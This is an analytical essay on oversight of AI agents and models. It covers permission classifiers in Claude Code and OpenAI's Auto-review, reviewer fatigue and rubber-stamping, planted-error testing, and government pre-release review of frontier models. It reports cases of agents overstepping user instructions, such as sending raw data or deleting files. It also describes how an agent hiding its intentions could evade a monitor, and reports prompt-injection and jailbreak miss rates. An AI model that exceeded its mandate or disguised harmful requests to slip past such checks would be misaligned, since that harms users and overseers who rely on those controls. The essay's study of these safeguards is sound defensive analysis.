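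The proposal included no procedure for removing a bad moderator, but dissatisfied readers could start a competing group. If a moderator left, the creation-bot would remove the group, yet Skirvin promised to keep any group that still had traffic. These rules would have conflicted in a robomoderated group, where a program could have gone on approving articles, including junk, long after its owner had left. Under the second rule, the group would have stayed because it still had traffic.

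Nobody built the hierarchy, so the proposal shows how much some experienced moderators expected of robomoderation in 1997, but not whether thousands of mostly automatic groups would have been worth reading.

### Deny, allow or ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate for AI agents that also sorts items three ways. It first applies deny rules, which block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then approve low-risk actions, and everything else goes to a person. Deny rules come first because otherwise a broad rule allowing every command in a folder could override a narrower one that forbids deleting the folder.

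The sorting depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. Reading a file changes nothing, so the program can usually allow it. Editing a file is also fairly safe if the system keeps earlier versions. Deleting a customer database is hard to undo and does serious damage, so the program should ask a person or refuse. Huang and Zhou warn that very broad categories block safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain. They propose a design but do not measure how well it works.

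STUMP relied heavily on who had written an article. With an agent, the author is the same for every action, and it may carry out hundreds of sensible commands and then misunderstand a request. A record of good behaviour is therefore a weaker reason to approve an agent's next action unread than to approve a poster's next article.

Users nevertheless create something close to a list of trusted posters when they tell an agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of the rules covered anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users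 inside OpenAI had rules allowing every command that began with "python".

Wang, Li and Tian point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that these permissions tend to expand and that agent tools have no systematic way to narrow them again. Of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026, 15 asked people to approve actions, 14 let them write rules, and 16 let them limit what the agent could reach. They counted none that used an AI model to judge whether an action matched what the user wanted.

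That last figure is hard to reconcile with Claude Code, one of the products they discuss, because Anthropic had described a classifier of roughly this kind in March. OpenAI added one to Codex, its programming agent, in April. But Wang and colleagues also raise two objections that apply to both products: an AI judge can't know preferences the user never expressed, and an attack that fools the agent may also fool the judge.

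### AI models that approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a program that sorts the agent's actions into those to allow and those to block. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. The classifier examines most other actions in up to two stages. First, a fast check gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons through the case and can overrule the first. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision.

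The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the fast check caught. In Anthropic's tests, the fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With both stages, the rates were 0.4% and 17%. At these rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, the fast check would flag about 850 harmless actions and nine harmful ones. After the second stage, about 40 harmless actions and eight harmful ones would still be flagged. Sending everything the fast check flagged to a person instead would catch about one more of the harmful actions, but would interrupt that person hundreds more times.

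When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and tries something safer. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running where no user can respond, it stops rather than continuing without approval.

OpenAI's Auto-review system lets an agent work without approval inside a restricted area called a sandbox. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The working agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

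The table gives the error rates that the two companies reported for their full systems.

| Test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Anthropic: 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | Missed 11% |
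| Anthropic: artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% |
| OpenAI: requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| OpenAI: artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 9.7% |
| OpenAI: artificial attacks through instructions hidden in other content | Missed 0.7% |

These figures don't show which product is better, because the companies used different tests. The 17% miss rate comes from the most realistic dangerous actions, but also from the smallest sample. About nine misses in 52 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack, and it rises to 9.8% when the test includes others, such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues say that most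 of the additional misses were not very serious.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. A list of trusted posters has a similar weakness, because it uses approval of a poster's earlier articles as a reason to approve the next one.

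In ordinary use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results are harder to interpret because users were not assigned to a mode at random, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

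A test by Trajectory Labs is only weak evidence for auto mode, because the models themselves provided most of the protection and left the classifier very little to improve. None of the 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded with auto mode on, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it.

### How many harmful items get through

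Suppose that a filter flags a share *s* of *H* harmful items and sends everything it flags to human reviewers rather than blocking any itself. The reviewers catch a share *c* of the harmful items they receive. Then *H*(1 − *s*) harmful items pass without human review and reviewers mistakenly approve another *Hs*(1 − *c*), so a total of *H*(1 − *s·c*) get through.

To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose ten of 1,000 actions are harmful. A person who reviews all 1,000 and catches 30% of the harmful ones lets seven through. Now suppose a filter escalates 100 actions, including nine of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of those because there is time to read each request properly. On average, 2.8 harmful actions get through, one that the filter allowed and 1.8 that the reviewer approved.

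If the filter blocked all 100 actions outright, only one harmful action would get through, but it would also stop 91 harmless ones. False alarms therefore matter a lot in deciding whether a filter should block an action or ask someone.

Sorting can also make things worse, as the last three rows of the table show.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions | Share the filter flags | Share people catch | Harmful actions that get through |
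|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 10 | No filter | 30% | 7 |
| Good filter, careful review | 10 | 90% | 80% | 2.8 |
| Good filter, review no better than before | 10 | 90% | 30% | 7.3 |
| Weak filter, careful review | 10 | 30% | 80% | 7.6 |
| Good filter, careful review, three times as many actions | 30 | 90% | 80% | 8.4 |

Sorting reduces harm only if *s* multiplied by the new catch rate is higher than the catch rate when people reviewed everything. In this example, careful review of the escalated actions reduces harm if the filter flags more than 37.5% of all harmful actions. Someone who already catches 80% without a filter has less to gain. If the filter flags 90%, that person must catch more than 89% of the escalated harmful actions to do better. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends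 human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

The catch rate might not rise. A reviewer with fewer requests has more time for each, but may also assume that the filter would have blocked anything really dangerous. Measuring how well the filter sorts doesn't show how well people catch errors in practice.

An agent that rarely stops also gets more done, so it has more chances to do harm. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If harmful actions rose by the same proportion, 3.5 would get through in the example instead of 2.8, still far fewer than seven. The tripling in the table is a much larger increase, but conceivable if people leave several agents running overnight.

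A filter's average performance is a poor guide to how well it stops a determined attacker. Someone who forged a trusted poster's name could get every article through, even if the filter caught 90% of other people's bad articles.

### Checking what the filter allows

Human reviewers can act only on the items a filter sends them. In the example with a good filter, even if the reviewer judged all 100 escalated actions correctly, one harmful action would still get through. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Auto-review. An agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where no one reviews its actions, or make a dangerous request look harmless.

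One answer is to have people check a random sample of the actions the filter allowed. If a sample of 300 includes no harmful actions, the true rate of harmful actions among those allowed is probably below 1%. A common rule of thumb is that when none are found, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of items checked. This assumes that the checkers recognize harm, and a tired checker who misses it could make a poor filter look good.

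Sampling finds a bad filter much more quickly than it confirms a good one. In the example, one of the 900 allowed actions is harmful, so a random check of 90 would find it only one time in ten. Checkers would need about 2,700 harmless results in a row to be reasonably confident that no more than one in 900 allowed actions is harmful. They can improve their odds of finding serious mistakes by checking a larger share of the actions that are hard to undo. They can also plant harmful examples to see whether the filter flags them, though invented examples may be easier to recognize than real ones.

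Checking actions afterwards can help developers improve the filter, but it won't restore a deleted file. For the most dangerous kinds of action, the program could hold a random few for human approval even when the filter would allow them.

Usenet readers did much of this checking. Every approved article was public, and readers soon complained if a robomoderator let junk through. Rejected articles were harder to check. Before a trial of moderation on the Cypherpunks mailing list in early 1997, Sandy Sandfort proposed sending every message he removed to a separate list so that subscribers could judge his decisions. An agent's allowed actions have no such audience, so a harmful command may go unnoticed among 899 harmless ones unless somebody has the job of reading the log.

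## Human approval of individual AI outputs

A newsgroup moderator with too much to read usually stopped responding, and articles stopped appearing. A user who gets too many requests from an AI agent tends to approve them instead, so user approval is more likely to fail open.

The difference probably comes from who wants the item to pass and who has to wait for it. When Greene left articles for comp.sys.sun in his mailbox, their authors had to wait, but he could get on with his own job. Approving an article also took more work than ignoring it. An agent's user has asked for the task and can't have the result until the agent continues. The user can approve a command with one key press, but to refuse it sensibly they have to read it and work out what the agent should do instead.

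The contrast may also arise partly because some failures were easier to notice than others. Readers could see when a group went silent, and volunteers later counted the silent groups. A group whose moderator approved articles unread could have looked normal for years. So while the Usenet record is good evidence that overloaded moderators fell silent, it does little to show that the others stayed careful.

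### Reviewers with less to gain

If this explanation is right, we would expect people to approve less readily when they don't need the result or don't have to wait for it, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment that contained none of their own work. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

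These testers had no use for the finished code, so wanting the result can't fully explain their approvals. They did have to answer each prompt before they could continue, which fits the idea that people approve to avoid delay. They also had no files of their own at risk, and someone protecting a real project might have refused more often. Anthropic published the result when it was making automatic checking the default, so a poor score for manual approval was in its interest.

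People who review code changes for shared software projects are more like moderators, because a change that an agent proposes waits in a list while the reviewer does something else. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, much as it might with an overloaded moderator. But the share of reviews that approved the change also rose, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

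Reviewers can therefore become slower and more lenient at the same time. Yu and colleagues suspect habit is the cause, partly because experienced reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. That is weak evidence, since reviewers who find fewer faults also have less to write. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by human programmers fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may just have improved, but this could not be checked because the study did not measure code quality directly.

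Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of permission prompts, although they want the task finished in both cases. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and objecting to it can get the user a better result. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people in a hurry will read a request if they can see some benefit in objecting. It doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan, because many of the rejections may be about taste.

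Who waits and who benefits helps explain which way an overloaded approval process fails, but it explains less well why reviewers miss so much before they become overloaded.

### How many bad requests people catch

Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people refused requests they should have refused.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
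| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompts with a summary of consequences | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval prompts would help. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which it filled with the raw invoice data several steps earlier. The request looks harmless, and nobody could discover what the file contains from the prompt alone.

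With ordinary prompts, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps reduced this to 32.5%. A summary that connected the earlier steps to the pending action reduced it to 24.2%, although its advantage over the log could be due to chance. People took 33 seconds with the summary, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Much of the apparent carelessness may therefore be due to a lack of information.

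Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the unrequested ones. They spent roughly eight seconds on each decision. Tiredness doesn't explain much of this failure, because they made only 18 decisions.

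Some of these approvals were not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both actions as overreach because the task required neither.

In another version, a model approved eight of the actions itself and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to a human reviewer. These reviewers saw far fewer prompts but were no more careful, refusing 53.9% of the overreach. Sorting requests in advance saves reviewers time, but this result is a reason to doubt that they will automatically spend it on the remaining requests.

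The experiments in the table used different tasks and different kinds of bad request, so their catch rates are not directly comparable. Still, the catch rate was lowest in the test where bad requests were rarest. Reviewers who have just found two bad requests have a reason to look for a third, but after approving 50 harmless commands they expect the next to be harmless too. Bad requests are probably rare in ordinary use, so a test in which half the requests are unsafe may overstate how well reviewers do.

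### Tired reviewers and absent ones

At one minute each, the 500 requests a day imagined in *Oversight Has a Capacity* would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, while the five requests would take five minutes. Nobody with other work to do can spend that long on approvals. At eight seconds each, the 500 requests would take a little over an hour, but a long command takes more than eight seconds to read and understand.

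*Oversight Has a Capacity* also simulates how a reviewer performs as requests accumulate. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%, after 65 requests. If this reviewer checks all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If the reviewer checks only 64% of the actions and software approves the rest, 42% of the dangerous ones get through.

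That result follows from the assumed decline, so it can't show that real reviewers behave this way. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did get worse, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But unlike the simulated reviewer, who starts out perfect, they missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. Part of their decline may also be because people who click without reading get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later results.

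In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If a program offers to stop asking after several approvals, a user could therefore give it permanent permission out of tiredness.

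*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how people who leave their work to agents lose the practice they need to spot mistakes in it. This decline is slower than fatigue, and a break won't cure it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and giving them ways to maintain their skills. It draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, so it is still uncertain how quickly people who approve agents' actions lose those skills.

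Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, perhaps out of justified trust as well as impatience.

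*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody was reviewing individual actions. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run whatever code the file contains. Six reports must have involved both problems.

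These reports are much better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails. A user who refuses a command that would have erased a disk has no damage to report, and without a count of such refusals, nobody can say how many disasters the prompts prevented.

### Telling a rubber stamp from a careful reviewer

An approval rate is weak evidence of what share of bad items a reviewer catches, since even a perfect reviewer approves 99% of items when only 1% are bad. Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and later reported 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests that should have been refused.

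Planting errors is a more direct way to estimate a reviewer's catch rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks occasionally insert a wrong but harmless action among the real requests. If the reviewer approves it, software stops it before it takes effect. The estimated catch rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer refuses.

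Suppose a reviewer catches all 60 planted errors in a test. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)^60. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses no more than about 5% of such errors. If the reviewer misses three of the 60, the upper limit rises to about 12%.

To collect 60 results when one request in 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer has to see 6,000 requests, which would take 120 working days at 50 a day. Planting an error in one request in ten would reduce this to 12 days, but the reviewer would soon learn to expect errors and might look harder than usual. A company can get an answer faster by combining results from many people. Anthropic's 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command each, which is enough to estimate that the average catch rate is between about 12% and 16%, but gives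 almost no information about any one tester.

The choice of errors also affects the result. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had AI models play three kinds of reviewer and judge the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. A fair test therefore needs errors that everyone agrees are errors, but those are often the easiest to notice, so a reviewer may do worse on real ones. Because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every error, the tester also has to count how many good requests the reviewer refuses.

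Decision time is easier to record. Someone who approves a 40-word command in one second has not read it. A slow approval is weaker evidence of how carefully the reviewer read, because they may have been doing something else. Timing should also start when the reviewer opens the request. In a study by Yu and colleagues, code reviewers took much longer to respond in their later reviews, but the requests may have been waiting in the queue for most of the extra time.

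Edits show that a reviewer has read at least part of an item. They are most useful as evidence for letters and reports, which often need small corrections, and less useful for a command that is either right or wrong. A low edit rate can mean that the reviewer isn't reading carefully or that the agent does good work. Decision times and edits can therefore identify reviewers who need testing, but planted errors better show what those reviewers miss.

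Hsu and colleagues propose that if the records show that people approve by reflex, a bank should classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when it is uncertain, even if its settings require approval for every important action. The bank would then have to justify the agent's access without relying on the reviewer. This rule is sensible, but so far it exists only in a working draft.

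### Replacing approval with later checks

A company can also start by having a person approve each output before it is released, then switch to checking outputs afterwards. For example, an AI program might issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the program's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

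During the first stage, the arrangement fails closed. If the physician falls ill, patients wait for their prescriptions. After the 100th patient, the program can keep prescribing even if no one has reviewed its recent decisions, so the arrangement fails open unless a rule stops the program when reviews fall behind.

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the program's error rate is probably below 3%, provided the physician would have noticed every error. A physician who notices only half of the errors could find none in 100 prescriptions even if the true rate were close to 6%. Including a few invented patients would help show whether the physician catches errors. For example, one might have a recorded allergy to the treatment the program appears to recommend.

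The physician could also choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the program's choice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. Choosing first would take more time, but 100 patients is a manageable number.

The second stage covers 400 patients. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, about four people will receive the wrong treatment before a physician looks at their case. A patient can usually stop using a skin cream and see a doctor. The same schedule would be harder to defend for a drug that can do lasting harm after one dose. The short list of treatments therefore helps keep patients safe.

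How well the third stage works depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the program treats 200 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them at random, and a new fault affects 1% of patients. The sample will include an affected patient about one week in five. On average, ten people will have received a wrong prescription by the time the physician sees the first case. Also checking every patient with an unusual medical history would probably find some faults sooner.

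The number of patients is also not enough reason by itself to relax supervision. If the company changes the program after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews may not apply to the new version. A safer plan would return to full approval after a major change and relax it only once the physician had done well at catching planted errors.

### Keeping approval for irreversible actions

Approval is most valuable before an irreversible action, because a later check can't undo it. Hsu and colleagues rank an agent's actions partly by reversibility. Approval matters more for releasing a payment, which a bank may not be able to recover, than for drafting an e-mail, which a person can discard. If five of an agent's 500 daily actions are irreversible, a person can review each of them for a minute and spend only five minutes a day.

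Software can also make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It asks beforehand only about access to sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. In 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. But the user still has to review the changes at the end, and could accept a long list without reading it.

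Wang and colleagues argue that another reason to keep a person involved is that some decisions depend on facts only the user knows. An AI checker may detect that an agent is about to delete a folder of old photographs but be unable to determine whether the user has another copy.

The case against approval is that it can give false assurance. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments because it believes the person approving them will catch 90% of the bad ones. If that person catches only 14%, 86 of every 100 bad payments will go out instead of the expected 10. If the company would otherwise have set a low spending limit or kept the agent away from its bank account, the approval step has made the company less safe.

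Users may also overestimate how well they are protected. In Yan's study, a third group set rules before the simulated day began, choosing whether the assistant could do things such as spend money always, never or only with permission. They mostly chose to be asked, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. People who set no rules and reviewed every action individually let through only 40%. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test that explanation, and not everyone in the third group was randomly assigned to it.

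People also don't always take more care when an action is irreversible. Among those asked to approve every action, 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 12 of 34 let it buy $12 of travel insurance. A prompt may also fail to show that an action is irreversible, as with the file for the auditor.

These objections are a good reason not to rely on approval alone, but they don't justify removing it from irreversible actions. Even a reviewer who catches one bad payment in seven prevents some losses, as long as the company keeps the spending limits it would have set without a reviewer. It should raise those limits only after tests with planted errors have shown that the reviewer catches most bad payments.

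Making approval take some effort may also help. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the checker is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending private data to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave that mode or run the command by hand. As with an article submitted to a moderated newsgroup, nothing goes out unless a person acts. This can work only for rare actions, because a user who met the same obstacle 50 times a day would soon look for a way to switch it off.

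## Approval of new AI models before release

Human approval should suit the release of new AI models. A company releases them only a few times a year, so nobody has to click through hundreds of requests, and everyone involved knows the decision matters. In the United States, the developer decides. Since June 2026, an executive order has invited developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release, but it gives the agencies no power to refuse a release. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, his administration used a different legal power that led Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use.

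### How the companies decide

Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees test a model for dangerous abilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 editions of Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board before going ahead. At both companies, the people who submit, approve and sell a model all work for the company, a conflict of interest that volunteer moderators didn't have.

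OpenAI's Astra is the most informative case. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed the model's development because of what it might do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first such commitment by a leading developer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August that it was pausing some model work and had introduced new safety practices.

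OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the release came in phases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

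Reaching the Critical level therefore delayed the release but did not prevent it. The 2025 edition of the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and OpenAI strengthened its protections before the launch. This is roughly how the rules are meant to work, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, tested the model against it, and judged the protections sufficient.

The delay shows that a company can hold back its own product even when doing so might help a rival. It doesn't show how much OpenAI's rules influenced the decision, because the government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline two months earlier, which gave OpenAI another reason to be careful.

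Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but it withdrew the commitment in February 2026. Part of its justification concerned what would happen if one developer paused alone. That concern is reasonable, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may achieve little except losing its lead. Still, outsiders can't rely much on a rule that a company can change by itself.

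In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Axios noted that both companies were expected to go public soon. The companies may both have been right, since they were judging different models.

Astra had been delayed, and on 29 September Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the next model, GPT-6.1, would probably be late too.

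### Thirty days and no veto

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary review with AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on the model's capabilities in cyberattack and defence. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and strengthen their defences.

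The order counts the 30 days back from the release to those partners. News reports often count them back from the public release, which may come later. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 June and to everyone on 1 July, the government's access would begin around 2 May.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or "preclearance". The reviewers can tell the developer about a serious problem, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. If they run out of time, the release can still go ahead. On paper, the review therefore fails open, unlike a moderated newsgroup, where a post does not appear until a moderator approves it.

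Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days. Trump postponed the first signing amid concerns about overregulation, and the final version was weaker.

The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but only a few companies had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

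The federal government was already testing AI models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had carried out 40 evaluations by early May, according to *Daily AI news* (2026), a news summary. OpenAI and Anthropic were already submitting their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to do the same.

### Four delayed models

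Four models show how long the delays lasted in practice.

| Model | What held it back | Dates in 2026 | Days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export controls, three days after launch | 12 June to 30 June | 18 | Return with a stricter safeguard |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same controls | 12 June to 26 June | 14 | Access for about 100 approved US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview at the government's request | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | Public release |
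| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own decision | 7 August to 3 September | 27 | Phased release with stronger protections |

None of these figures is the length of a review under the August framework. The government had seen GPT-5.6 before the preview began, so that review took longer than 13 days. The count for Astra starts with the first report of the delay.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its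 users' nationality quickly, so it switched both off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted this by getting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, produced the same demonstration.

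Anthropic wanted its product back, so its test results call for some caution, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The government's case is harder to judge because, according to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence by the time the company shut the models down.

The dispute led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. How much the new classifier improved safety depends on whether attackers could easily have used another model instead.

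Comparing a model with its rivals is a sensible way to judge one release, but it is risky when used repeatedly. If reviewers approve each model that is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, the danger could increase greatly over many releases, even if each approval looks reasonable.

The process for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less abrupt. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before the launch, then began with a small group of partners at the government's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to *ChatGPT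 creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

Several agencies took part in these decisions, so one slow agency can delay approval. Anthropic says it dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in late June other agencies had agreed that Fable 5 could return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not.

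It's unclear how many people did the testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, points out that the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't specify what resources the agencies will have to develop their tests.

### How many reviews at once

Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and each review takes the full 30 days. By Little's law, an average of 24 × 30/365, or about two, would be in review at once. CAISI's 40 evaluations would be a similar pace, 20 a year, if they were spread over two years.

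If an average of two submissions were in review at a time and they arrived at random, five or more would be in review on about one day in 20. Such days would probably be more common in practice, because competing companies often launch at about the same time. In late June, for example, Anthropic's two models and GPT-5.6 were all waiting for clearance.

These numbers are far smaller than the number of submissions a newsgroup moderator receives, and a government could hire enough people to review 24 models a year. Two things could change that. One is reviewing every important update as well. With three updates per model, reviewers would receive 96 submissions a year and have about eight in review at a time.

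The other option would be to keep approving customers one by one. That was manageable for GPT-5.6, whose preview had 20 partners. If 1,000 companies a month applied for access and each application took two working days to review, about 100 applications would be in review at any time. Officials would have the kind of workload that leads other reviewers to approve out of habit.

### What a month of testing can find

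Time is a bigger constraint than volume. Testers can only give a model inputs and observe its responses, and users might try a practically unlimited number of inputs.

In all the testing before Fable 5's launch, no one found a universal jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards for a whole class of dangerous tasks. That is encouraging, but the safeguards could still fail many times. If the testers spent 3,000 hours looking, the rule of thumb for samples with no hits implies that skilled attackers might still find one every 1,000 hours. In 100,000 hours, they could find as many as 100.

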